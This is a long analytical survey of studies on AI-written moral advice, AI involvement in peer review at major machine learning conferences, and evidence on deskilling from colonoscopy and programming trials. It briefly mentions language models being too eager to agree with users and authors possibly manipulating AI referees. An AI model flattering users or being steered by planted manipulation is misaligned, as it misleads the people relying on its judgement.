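Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 American adults to rate explanations of why certain actions were right or wrong. GPT-4 had written some and people had written the others, but the adults weren't told which were which. On average, they rated GPT-4's explanations higher, but the human writers were university undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's higher ratings to its style.

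In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a New York University philosopher who answers readers' moral dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. The Decoder reports that 900 people rated both sets of advice on 50 of these dilemmas. They thought GPT-4o's advice was more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such studies should be treated with caution because the dilemmas are so difficult. The correctness ratings measure only how correct the advice seemed to people recruited online.

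Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, repeated the comparison with better-qualified judges. They recruited 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi), of whom 17 took part, along with 69 business students and 100 people from an online panel. They used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after GPT-4's release, so its training data could not have included Appiah's answers. They point out that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the dilemmas used in the earlier study. To reduce differences in style, they gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate.

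Some participants rated single pieces of advice for usefulness on a scale from 1 to 7, and the two sources scored about equally. Others saw advice from both sources side by side and chose GPT-4's as more useful 57 per cent of the time. The share was 59.6 per cent among the online panel, 55.5 per cent among the experts and 51.3 per cent among the business students. Only the online panel's preference was statistically significant.

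Only 11 experts made these choices, so the result is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds that an expert would prefer GPT-4's advice runs from 0.51 to 3.00, which corresponds to choosing GPT-4 between about a third and three-quarters of the time. The experts may therefore have had a clear preference for either source. The team gathered these ratings in 2023, and GPT-4 is now well out of date.

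Advice can be useful without being correct. A man who wants to stop visiting his difficult father may find it useful to be told that stopping is morally acceptable, even if it isn't. Appiah has no set of known correct answers against which to check whether it is.

### Judging without an answer key

Developers who tried to build moral expertise into software also faced the problem that experts disagree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early system that learned from a medical ethicist. She considered cases such as a patient refusing treatment, rated how strongly each possible response affected four moral duties, and stated which response was right. MedEthEx then searched for a rule that would explain all her answers and predict her verdict on new cases. It needed one definite answer for every case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who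 disagreed. Because medical ethicists disagree about particular cases, principles and even which overall framework to use, a perfect score would show only that MedEthEx agreed with its trainer.

Using the public's judgement as the answer key does not solve this. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes research in which Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two older ChatGPT models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The models ranked the situations in much the same order as people did, but their ratings clearly differed from people's for 52 of them. They tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse. These differences show that the models failed to predict public opinion, but not whether the models or the people were right. Most people in many past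 societies accepted slavery, so a model that matched their ratings perfectly would have been wrong about it.

A political theory paper does contain some claims that a referee can check. The table gives four from Claude's paper.

| Claim in the paper | How a referee could check it |
|---|---|
| Tocqueville wrote that the majority draws a "formidable circle around thought" | Look up the passage |
| An 1840 letter shows that Mill shared Tocqueville's worry about independent thought | Read the letter and decide whether it supports this |
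| Political theorists lack a concept for this kind of power | Search the literature and decide which existing concepts come close |
| Democratic theory has an incomplete account of what self-government requires | Argue about what self-government is |

A wrong quotation is the easiest of these errors to prove, but readers may still not notice it. The paper's use of the letter may be a greater risk, because it paraphrases the crucial passage instead of quoting it. A reader has no reason to suspect a fluent paraphrase, and she would have to find the letter herself to check it.

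Referees may also disagree about which faults matter. The paper treats Tocqueville as responding to the rise of cheap newspapers, though it concedes that he says little about the press in the chapters it discusses. A historian of political thought might reject the paper for attributing to Tocqueville a concern he may not have had. A theorist who wanted a useful concept for thinking about AI companies might not mind, because the concept could be sound even if the history was wrong. These two referees would be applying different standards, unlike experts who code texts differently while using the same codebook.

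Theorists can still make progress without knowing the right answer. They find contradictions, counterexamples, and definitions that cover cases they should exclude. A critic could ask, for example, whether a state school system also has epistemic domination over children. If it does, the paper needs to explain why schools are acceptable and search engines are not. The critic doesn't need to know the right theory of democracy to raise this objection, and could raise it as easily against a model's paper as against a colleague's. Such objections can show that an argument fails, but an argument that survives them may still be wrong.

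### Moral testimony

Philosophers disagree about whether it would be enough to accept a model's moral conclusions on trust, even if they were always right. Long before language models existed, philosophers had the same dispute about human advisers, under the name of moral testimony.

Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but Eleanor does not understand why, so she cannot explain the conclusion or work out what follows for leather or eggs. Hills thinks this matters because a good person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right. If Eleanor gives up meat only because her friend said so, she does the right thing, but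 not for those reasons.

Claude's summary of its paper mentions a related worry from Mill's *On Liberty*, that a true belief decays into "dead dogma" when nobody challenges it. The term fits Eleanor's belief quite well.

Sarah McGrath observes that deferring to others on a purely moral question seems odd in a way that deferring on other questions does not. Nobody is surprised when a traveller believes a stranger about the way to the station. But if someone who knew all the facts about how farmers treat animals believed, solely on an expert's word, that eating them was wrong, most people would find this peculiar. McGrath regards this as a puzzle for moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If such facts exist, some people should be better at discovering them, and others should be able to rely on those people. She suggests that part of the difficulty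 is identifying the experts, because there is no independent way to check a moral adviser's record.

Her point about track records applies directly to AI. Historians have at least an imperfect measure of how accurate Aeneas's dates are, but a person who defers to a model about eating meat has no comparable measure. *Limitations of Computational Morality* similarly argues that proposals to improve people morally through AI assume that moral expertise is possible and that a machine could have it, both of which their supporters still need to show.

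Defenders of moral testimony reply that people rely on it constantly, and often should. Paulina Sliwa argues that someone who suspects self-interest is distorting her judgement may do better to trust a friend than to keep thinking. That seems right for the man with the difficult father, because he has an obvious reason to favour the answer he wants. A model with no stake in his family could also help him, although models can be too eager to agree with their users. Hills can accept that he should take the advice and still say that he would be better off understanding why it is right.

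Much of this dispute concerns verdicts given without reasons, but language models usually give reasons. If Eleanor's friend had explained how farm animals suffer and why that matters morally, Eleanor could have assessed the argument without having to trust her friend. A person who works through a model's argument has likewise not delegated the judgement. Someone who reads the argument, finds it fluent and accepts the conclusion is closer to Eleanor's position of trusting her friend's verdict, though they may not feel that they are.

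### Whether it matters who wrote the argument

On one view, the author is irrelevant because an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whoever wrote it. A reader who gained a new insight from Claude's paper would have no reason to give it up after learning that Claude wrote it.

In the main experiment by Meincke and colleagues, readers were about seven percentage points more likely to prefer a human's advice to an AI's when they knew which was which. The experiment assigned 642 people to three groups. The first saw only the dilemmas, and 72.6 per cent preferred to get advice from a human expert rather than from an AI such as ChatGPT. The second read labelled advice from Appiah and GPT-4, and chose Appiah's as more useful 53.2 per cent of the time. The third read the same advice without labels and chose Appiah's 46.3 per cent of the time. If knowing that an AI wrote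 the paper affected Mounk in the same way, a referee who didn't know might have liked Claude's paper even more than he did.

Still, it is reasonable for readers to pay some attention to the source, because they take much of any paper on trust. The introduction to Claude's paper names Google, Meta and OpenAI as companies that shape how people think, but not Anthropic, which makes Claude. Three examples are too few to show bias, and the argument would apply to Anthropic too. But a reader who knew that Claude had written the paper might notice the omission, while one who thought Mounk had written it probably would not. Hardwig's layman could refuse to defer to an expert with a stake in the outcome only if he knew who the expert was.

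People also value some arguments because they express a person's considered view. When a philosopher publishes a defence of pacifism, critics can hold her to it, ask how it applies to a new war and see whether she changes her mind. A student who wants to know what Dennett thought about free will needs Dennett's answer, even if a model could produce a better one. Claude's paper uses phrases such as "I want to suggest", but Mounk does not say that he holds the view. Claude could presumably write an equally polished case against it if asked.

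Oliver (2026), in *AI and the future of the humanities*, doubts that this consideration will protect humanities scholars. He spent about 45 minutes asking Claude and GPT-6 Astra whether eighteenth-century moral writers other than Adam Smith often used the phrase "self-command". He writes that he cares what people think, but that on a question like this he also just wants to know the truth. His example suits his argument because anyone can check the answer in the original texts. The same is true of some questions in political theory, such as what Mill wrote to Tocqueville, but less so of whether AI companies undermine self-government. On that question, a reader may well want to know who is prepared to defend the answer.

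A person can adopt an AI-written argument as her own view. Mounk writes that he would have thought more highly of a fellow student who had brought Claude's paper to his department's graduate workshop. The student would have had to answer questions there, such as whether newspaper owners in Tocqueville's day had the same power as Google, and whether a public broadcaster has it now. The expert-level talk that Tao proposes for mathematicians would test her grasp of the argument in much the same way. The audience at a political theory workshop could also ask whether she believed the conclusion.

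## Peer review by AI systems

Journals and conferences rely on referees, specialists who read a submitted paper and advise whether to publish it. AI systems that help with this work fill the role Messeri and Crockett called Arbiter. The largest trials of these systems have been in computer science, where the leading conferences publish full papers, as journals do in other fields.

According to the chairs of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a referee judges whether a paper is correct and whether it is significant. A paper is correct if convincing evidence supports its main claims, and significant if its finding is new, unexpected and important. The chairs consider significance entirely subjective and correctness mostly objective, though checking correctness can take a huge amount of work. Novelty seems to fall in between, because a referee can search for earlier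 papers but must judge whether any of them is too similar.

The number of papers is growing faster than the number of people qualified to judge them. The table combines figures from ICLR, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026).

| Conference | Earlier submissions | Submissions in 2026 |
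|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 11,603 (2025) | 19,525 |
| International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) | 6,538 (2023) | 24,661 |
| Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) | About 15,000 (2025) | More than 30,000 |

ICLR's submissions rose by 68 per cent in a year, but its reviewer pool grew by only 18 per cent. For 2027, the conference limited each author to 20 papers, and newcomers to one paper without a co-author qualified to review. It apparently still received about 60,000 submissions, more than in all its previous years combined. That figure comes from a social media post by Hiemstra (2026), who calls AI reviewing "completely insane" and suggests that conferences should invite their speakers instead. At four reviews per paper, 60,000 submissions would need 240,000 reviews, compared with the 76,139 that ICLR (2026) counted for the previous conference.

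### How often human referees disagree

In 2014, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) compared the decisions of two independent committees. The committees disagreed on about 25 per cent of papers (recounted in Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*).

This is worse than it sounds. Suppose each committee accepted 25 papers out of 100, close to ICLR's 27 per cent in 2026. If they disagreed on 25 papers, they must have agreed on only 12 or 13 acceptances, so each committee would have turned down about half of the papers that the other accepted. Two committees drawing lots would disagree on 37 or 38 papers. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement used for coding texts, would be about

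1 − 25/37.5 = 0.33

A system that rejected every paper would agree with either committee's decisions 75 per cent of the time, exactly as often as the two committees agreed with each other. Researchers therefore learn little about an AI referee from how often it agrees with human decisions.

Human referees also miss errors. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the researchers had inserted. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that the detection company GPTZero found more than 50 hallucinated claims (ones made up by a language model) in ICLR 2026 submissions. Several human reviewers had missed them.

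### Comments on referees' drafts at ICLR 2025

Thakkar and colleagues tested a modest use of AI, in which a system gave referees feedback on their reviews but left them to judge the paper. The system used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to look for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. An hour after a referee submitted a review, it could post suggestions visible only to the referee and the programme chairs. Referees were free to ignore the suggestions.

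The team randomly chose whether none, half or all of each paper's reviews would be eligible for comments. Referees revised 26.6 per cent of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4 per cent in the control group. Selection for comments lengthened a review by about 14 words on average. The acceptance rate was 32.3 per cent for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8 per cent for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

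Two AI researchers then compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 pairs. Thakkar and colleagues had chosen these pairs from reviews whose writers adopted most of the suggestions, so the figure does not apply to revised reviews in general. The researchers judged clarity and usefulness to authors, and a review can become clearer and more specific while its main criticism stays wrong.

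The system rarely pointed out that a referee had misunderstood the paper, because its developers required it to prove any misunderstanding with a direct quotation. Most of its comments asked for more detail, and some referees let it supply that detail. One referee had complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The system offered two sample questions about other visual tasks, and the referee made the review more specific by pasting both in word for word.

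### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

For its 2026 conference, AAAI added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. The AI review appeared alongside at least two human ones and gave no score or recommendation. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn. It could run code to test the mathematics and could search the web for earlier work. It then checked and revised its draft. It finished all the reviews in under a day for less than $1 per paper, using computing credits donated by OpenAI.

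Biswas and colleagues invited authors and committee members to rate human and AI reviews on a scale from −2 to 2, and received 5,834 responses. AI reviews scored higher on six of nine criteria. Their largest lead, 0.67 points, was for identifying technical errors. But respondents thought that AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors themselves (by 0.22 points) and to overemphasize minor issues (by 0.38).

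These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy. Respondents volunteered and knew which reviews came from AI. Authors also supplied about two-thirds of the ratings of human reviews but under a third of the ratings of AI reviews, so the averages partly compare different groups of people. Authors received the questionnaire with their reviews, before most could have checked every alleged error. A long list of specific errors can impress a reader who does not yet know how many are real. A better test would have specialists check each alleged error in a random sample of reviews, without knowing who wrote them.

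Biswas and colleagues tested AI reviews by having a language model insert 783 errors into papers from the previous year's conference and another model judge whether the reviews caught them.

| Type of inserted error | Caught with a single prompt | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |

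The full system caught 64 per cent of the errors overall, while human referees caught a quarter to a third in the trials reviewed in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. The comparison is only suggestive, because no human referees took the AAAI test and errors that a model inserts may be easier for another model to find. The test also did not count false alarms.

The system was weakest at judging significance. The most common complaint in respondents' written comments was that it often misjudged how new or important a paper was. AAAI's committee members seem to have treated the reviews as advice, since only 13.8 per cent said the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

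### Letting referees use AI at ICML and NeurIPS

ICML 2026 randomly assigned some papers and referees to one of two policies. One banned any use of language models in reviewing. The other let referees use them to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to find the paper's strengths and weaknesses or suggest points to raise.

The policy made almost no difference to decisions. About 27 per cent of papers were accepted under each policy, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. Reviews under the permissive policy were slightly longer, and area chairs, who oversee the referees, rated them very slightly higher.

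However, the trial compared two policies, and many referees broke the one they had agreed to. In an anonymous survey, 22.5 per cent of those under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5 per cent of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one prohibited use. The groups' actual use of AI therefore differed less than the policies did, which would hide part of any effect that AI had on their judgement.

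NeurIPS designed its 2026 experiment to observe how referees use AI. Referees who consent are randomly assigned, for each paper, to work alone, use a language model freely, or use it with more structured guidance. The conference records every exchange with the model. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing how the referee worked, which avoids a major weakness of the AAAI survey. But they will still rate how good a review seems, and referees who volunteer may use AI more carefully than those who don't.

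### Undisclosed AI reviews

Referees were using AI before conferences ran these trials. Thakkar and colleagues cite an estimate that 10.6 per cent of ICLR 2024 reviewers had used language models for writing help. The AI-detection company Pangram estimated that 21 per cent of ICLR 2026 reviews were written entirely by AI, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025).

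These estimates depend on detectors, which have trouble distinguishing AI-written reviews from human reviews polished with AI. Kim and colleagues describe a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors frequently classed polished human reviews as AI-written. If people wrote 60,000 of ICLR's reviews, even a 1% false-positive rate would mean 600 were wrongly flagged as AI-written.

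ICLR called the accuracy of AI detectors "far from perfect". It ran two detectors and alerted area chairs only when both classed a review as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs then decided whether the review was poor. Using two detectors helps less if polished prose misleads both. But the policy sensibly puts the quality of the review first, since a referee may have reached a sound judgement and used AI to express it.

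ICML marked the papers it sent out so that the organisers could recognise reviews written by feeding the paper to a language model. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* reports that they flagged about 800 reviews, checked every one by hand and rejected about 500 papers that the responsible referees had submitted. This method should produce few false accusations, but it misses anyone who uses AI in another way. In the survey, a larger share of referees admitted breaking the ban than the organisers caught.

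AI use may also make referees more generous. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an analysis of ICLR reviews in which scores in AI-assisted reviews were about 0.14 points higher than in other reviews of the same papers. ICML's trial found no such difference between its two policies. I put more weight on the ICML result as evidence about policy because the trial was randomised, but it cannot rule out an effect among referees who have AI write the whole review.

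### One model reviewing thousands of papers

If AAAI's system misreads a certain kind of table, every paper with such a table is at risk, whereas a human referee who makes the same mistake harms only the few papers she reviews. Respondents reported that the system made errors reading equations and tables. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* gives a similar example of an apparently AI-written review that criticized a paper for "too much empty space", probably because the model had failed to read a figure.

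Extra referees help only if they make different mistakes. AAAI's system missed 36 per cent of the inserted errors. Two referees who each missed 36 per cent independently would both miss only 13 per cent (0.36 × 0.36). Running the same model twice would leave more errors undetected, and if it missed the same ones each time, the second run would add nothing.

Voss focuses on the opposite problem, that AI referees are inconsistent. In a University of Auckland study, the most consistent model repeated its score across all ten runs for only 56.5 per cent of papers. This test is demanding, because a model that gave its usual score about 94 per cent of the time on every paper would get roughly the same result (0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54). Averaging several runs would remove much of this random variation, but not an error shared by all the runs.

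Different models can score the same work very differently. *Can AI replace human paper reviewers* reports that three AI reviewers did so at Stanford's Agents for Science conference, where AI systems wrote the papers. A mixture of models is therefore safer than a single one, although models that disagree about scores can still overlook the same flaw. A conference's choice of model could also decide which papers succeed. ICLR's chairs think a research community should apply its collective taste when judging significance, but relying on a single model would apply one taste to the whole field.

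### Writing to suit the model

Authors can now get AI feedback before they submit. ICML offered Google's Paper Assistant Tool in January 2026, and the tool generated feedback on about 4,500 papers, usually within about half an hour. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, by Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, describes its extension to ICLR.

An author who fixes a faulty proof because of such feedback improves her paper. But if a conference also used an AI referee, she could keep revising until a similar model found no more faults, whether or not the changes improved the research. Some respondents to the AAAI survey feared that authors would tailor their papers to AI referees in this way. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* also warns that authors may try to manipulate AI referees directly.

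Authors could plausibly learn to tailor their papers to an AI reviewer, but ICML's programme doesn't test whether they do, because the tool's comments were separate from the review process and no referee saw them. Researchers could test this by having both an AI system and human specialists score papers before and after revision, without telling either which version they were reading. If the AI's scores rose much more than the specialists', authors would be learning to raise the AI's scores.

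### AI as author, referee and reader

In the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project, AI systems write, referee and rank economics papers in a closed loop, but the project's verifier found severe errors in most of the papers.

Ordinary conferences have a much weaker version of this loop. Plagiarism Today reports that 9 per cent of ICLR 2026 papers were more than half AI-generated. If AI-written reviews were spread evenly across papers, about 2 per cent of all reviews, or roughly 1,400, were written by AI about mostly AI-written papers. The true number could differ, because the figures for papers and reviews both come from a detector and AI-written reviews may not be spread evenly.

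The loop can also form without anyone breaking a rule. An author may revise a paper with Google's tool, and a referee may then use a language model to help understand the paper and polish the review. ICML's permissive policy allowed both of the referee's uses, which were the two that reviewers reported most often. If the model's summary leaves out a weakness, the referee may never think to look for it, even though she has made every judgement herself.

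Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, worry that the range of ideas may gradually shrink into "AI groupthink" when developers train new models on the output of earlier ones. Peer review could add to this if AI referees favoured papers that resembled their training data and those papers then became training data. The conference trials do not measure this effect because each covers a single round of reviewing.

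*AI's latest casualty* argues that peer review breaks down when nobody can trace a judgement to a person. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* addresses this by requiring referees who use AI on a review to disclose it and attach their own original assessment and their exchanges with the model. Some referees will ignore the rule or have AI write the "original" too. When referees comply, the chairs can compare the original assessment with the final review to see whether the model changed the verdict or only the wording.

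## Measured effects on skill and on the range of research

A referee who has drafted her reviews with a language model for years may become worse at judging papers without one. To find out, researchers would need to know how well she judged papers before she started using the model, and academic fields rarely keep such records. Hospitals keep records of how well doctors perform, so some of the clearest evidence on lost skill comes from medicine.

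### Endoscopists working without AI

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge endoscopists partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Some hospitals now use AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen as the camera moves.

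*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill after working with AI. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined only colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after.

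The endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were alike, the endoscopists were missing about one in five of the cases they would previously have caught.

But the patients may not have been alike. Once the centres had AI, they may have used it more for people likely to have growths, which would have left fewer growths to find in the unaided examinations. Suppose endoscopists find adenomas in 50 per cent of high-risk patients and 20 per cent of the rest. To explain the whole fall, the share of high-risk patients would have had to drop from 28 to 8 per cent:

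Before: 0.28 × 50% + 0.72 × 20% = 28.4%

After: 0.08 × 50% + 0.92 × 20% = 22.4%

That is a very large shift, and the detection rate was still lower after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors, so patient mix probably explains at most part of the fall.

Workload could also have contributed. If endoscopists saw more patients each day after the AI was introduced, they may have hurried or grown tired, and so missed more growths without losing any skill. Records of their daily caseloads and the length of each examination would help to distinguish this effect from a loss of skill. The review suggests seasonal variation and longer-term trends as other possible explanations.

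Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) got a different result in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The team counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, because this measure needs no laboratory test to identify the growth.

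| Phase | Less experienced endoscopists (7) | Experienced endoscopists (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 31.9% | 28.3% |
| With AI | 39.5% | 26.7% |
| After giving up AI | 36.3% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced endoscopists while they had it. Most of the gain that seemed to remain afterwards is an artefact of who did the examinations. The three who did the fewest in the last phase had started with the three lowest detection rates, so their results counted for less in the group's final rate. When Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34).

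This is weaker evidence against deskilling than it looks. The less experienced endoscopists had more than a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

Both findings could also be right. The Polish endoscopists alternated between examinations with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it when the team tested them. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after people stop using AI. They cite a study in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on. Endoscopists who are used to waiting for a box on the screen might also wait for one on days without AI. They could break that habit in a few weeks, but a lost ability would take longer to recover. Most scholars who use AI will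 keep using it, so they are more like the Polish endoscopists. The Norwegian trial is more relevant to what would happen if a system were withdrawn.

A randomised trial could control for patient mix, workload and season together. Each hospital would randomly assign its endoscopists to work with or without AI. Both groups would then do unaided examinations on randomly chosen days every few months, and again after the first group stopped using AI. Researchers would need roughly 820 unaided examinations per group at each test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, and more in practice because examinations by the same endoscopist tend to be similar. They could also show everyone the same recordings with known growths, which would remove differences between patients, although watching a recording is easier than steering a camera.

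### Learning a skill with AI

The Polish endoscopists already had the skill they may have lost. A student who delegates from the start may never acquire it.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) describe a randomised trial they ran at Anthropic with 52 programmers. All used Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution, and everyone could search the web. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

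Programmers who used AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those who did not, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). If scores in both groups followed a bell curve, the average programmer with AI did better than only about 23 per cent of those without it. The AI group was about two minutes faster, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The median programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it. The largest gap in quiz scores was on finding errors, which is also the skill people need to check an AI system's code.

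The programmers with AI used it in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns.

| How programmers used the AI | Number | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find or check for errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
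| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

Programmers who asked for explanations scored about as well as the group without AI, or better. Those who typed out the AI's code by hand learned no more than those who pasted it, so effort seems to have helped only when it involved thinking about the code. The programmers who did best worked almost the same way as those who delegated fully, until they asked the AI follow-up questions.

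These groups are very small, and the programmers chose how to use the AI. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or quicker to learn. Shen and Tamkin randomised access, so their trial is good evidence that access lowered scores on average, but it can't establish that asking for explanations would have helped the people who delegated.

The trial's conditions also encouraged delegation, because the programmers received a flat $150 and instructions to finish as fast as possible, and most had no reason to think they would need Trio again. Someone learning a method for her own doctorate would have more reason to study it. But today's coding agents do far more of the work than the chat assistant in the trial, so they give users fewer chances to learn.

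*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite. Undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it under supervision, with or without AI, then took tests unaided. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to put the average student with AI ahead of about 61 per cent of those without. The gain was still there a week later. But the quality of their essays, which Contractor and Reyes used to measure higher-order skills, changed little.

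The two trials probably conflict because learners used AI for different things. A student can learn facts from a clear explanation even if an AI wrote it. But students learn to find errors in code by practising, and they lose that practice when an assistant fixes the errors for them. Expert judgement seems closer to finding errors in code, since a referee who suspects a flaw has to search for it herself.

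AI companies have records of how millions of people use their systems, but these can't show whether users are learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the "stock–formation gap". Usage records show people using skills they already have, but provide much less evidence about whether the next generation is acquiring any. Controlled studies can test what people learn, but so far only on a small scale.

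Doctoral programmes are well placed to run a larger study. Heidari and Mohseni recommend that students analyse data live in their qualifying examinations and critique unfamiliar work, to show that they can do the core tasks of their field themselves. The same examination could measure how AI use affects those skills. A group of universities could randomly assign first-year students to work without AI, to use it only for explanations, or to use it freely. A year later, every student would analyse a dataset and critique a seriously flawed draft paper unaided. A second test after another year would show whether any differences had lasted.

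Enforcing the rules would be difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the second pilot despite stricter warnings. They solved the problem by switching to another recruitment platform and recording participants' screens, which no university could do for a year. Researchers could still compare students by the rule they were given, but cheating would make the effect of AI look smaller than it is.

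### The loss of junior research posts

Kustov's worry about apprenticeships in social science applies to other fields too. If AI does the tasks that used to justify hiring students and postdocs, fewer of them will learn to do research by working on someone else's project, even if they all use AI sensibly.

Many of the scientists *Nature* interviewed in 2026 said demand was already falling for people who write code or do basic data analysis. Xuanhe Zhao, a mechanical engineer at MIT, said that AI already does this work much better than entry-level scientists. Liu (2026), a reporter for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, writes that laboratory technicians and early-career researchers who do experiments are safer for now. Automated laboratories still struggle with delicate tasks and with interpreting complicated results. These interviews show what some scientists expect or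 have noticed, but not how many jobs have been lost.

Employment data are quantitative but cover a much wider group of workers. A Stanford study used payroll records for more than 26 million American workers. According to a summary by the AI vendor IntuitionLabs, it found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below the level it would have reached had it kept pace with less exposed jobs. The gap had been 15 per cent a year earlier. The Stanford researchers describe this as a pattern and do not claim that AI caused it. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York doubt that AI alone explains the slowdown in entry-level hiring.

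Research posts also depend heavily on public money. According to the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, changes in American funding mean fewer laboratories will win grants and many won't be able to take new members. Neuroscience programmes were wary of admitting a large class in autumn 2026. A laboratory that loses its grant will hire fewer postdocs whether or not it uses AI, so a fall in junior posts since 2025 can't simply be attributed to AI.

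Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences for *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* published in 2026. Papers that used AI had an average of 1.99 junior authors, compared with 2.89 for other papers. The difference was smaller for established authors, who averaged 3.58 on papers that used AI and 4.01 on others. The study classed researchers as junior if they had not yet been the last author of a paper, the position that usually goes to the project leader.

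AI projects may have smaller teams because AI is replacing junior scientists, or because the projects involve less laboratory work. Training a neural network on published images takes fewer people at the bench than collecting the images, but so would analysing them without AI. Comparing AI papers with other computational papers on similar topics would better distinguish the two explanations.

Hao and colleagues also report that junior scientists who used AI became project leaders about 1.4 years sooner. AI might therefore benefit the juniors who get a post while reducing the number of posts. The study's evidence that AI users were more likely to become leaders at all is weak, because it meets only a threshold of p < 0.2, much looser than usual, and in only four of the six disciplines.

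A funder could test how AI computing credits affect hiring by awarding them by lottery when too many laboratories apply. It would then compare how many students and postdocs the winning and losing laboratories hired over the next three years. Funding cuts would affect both groups, so a difference in hiring could be attributed to the credits.

### Topics across 41 million papers

Hao and colleagues are better known for their findings on the range of research. They studied papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They excluded computer science and mathematics, where many papers are about AI itself.

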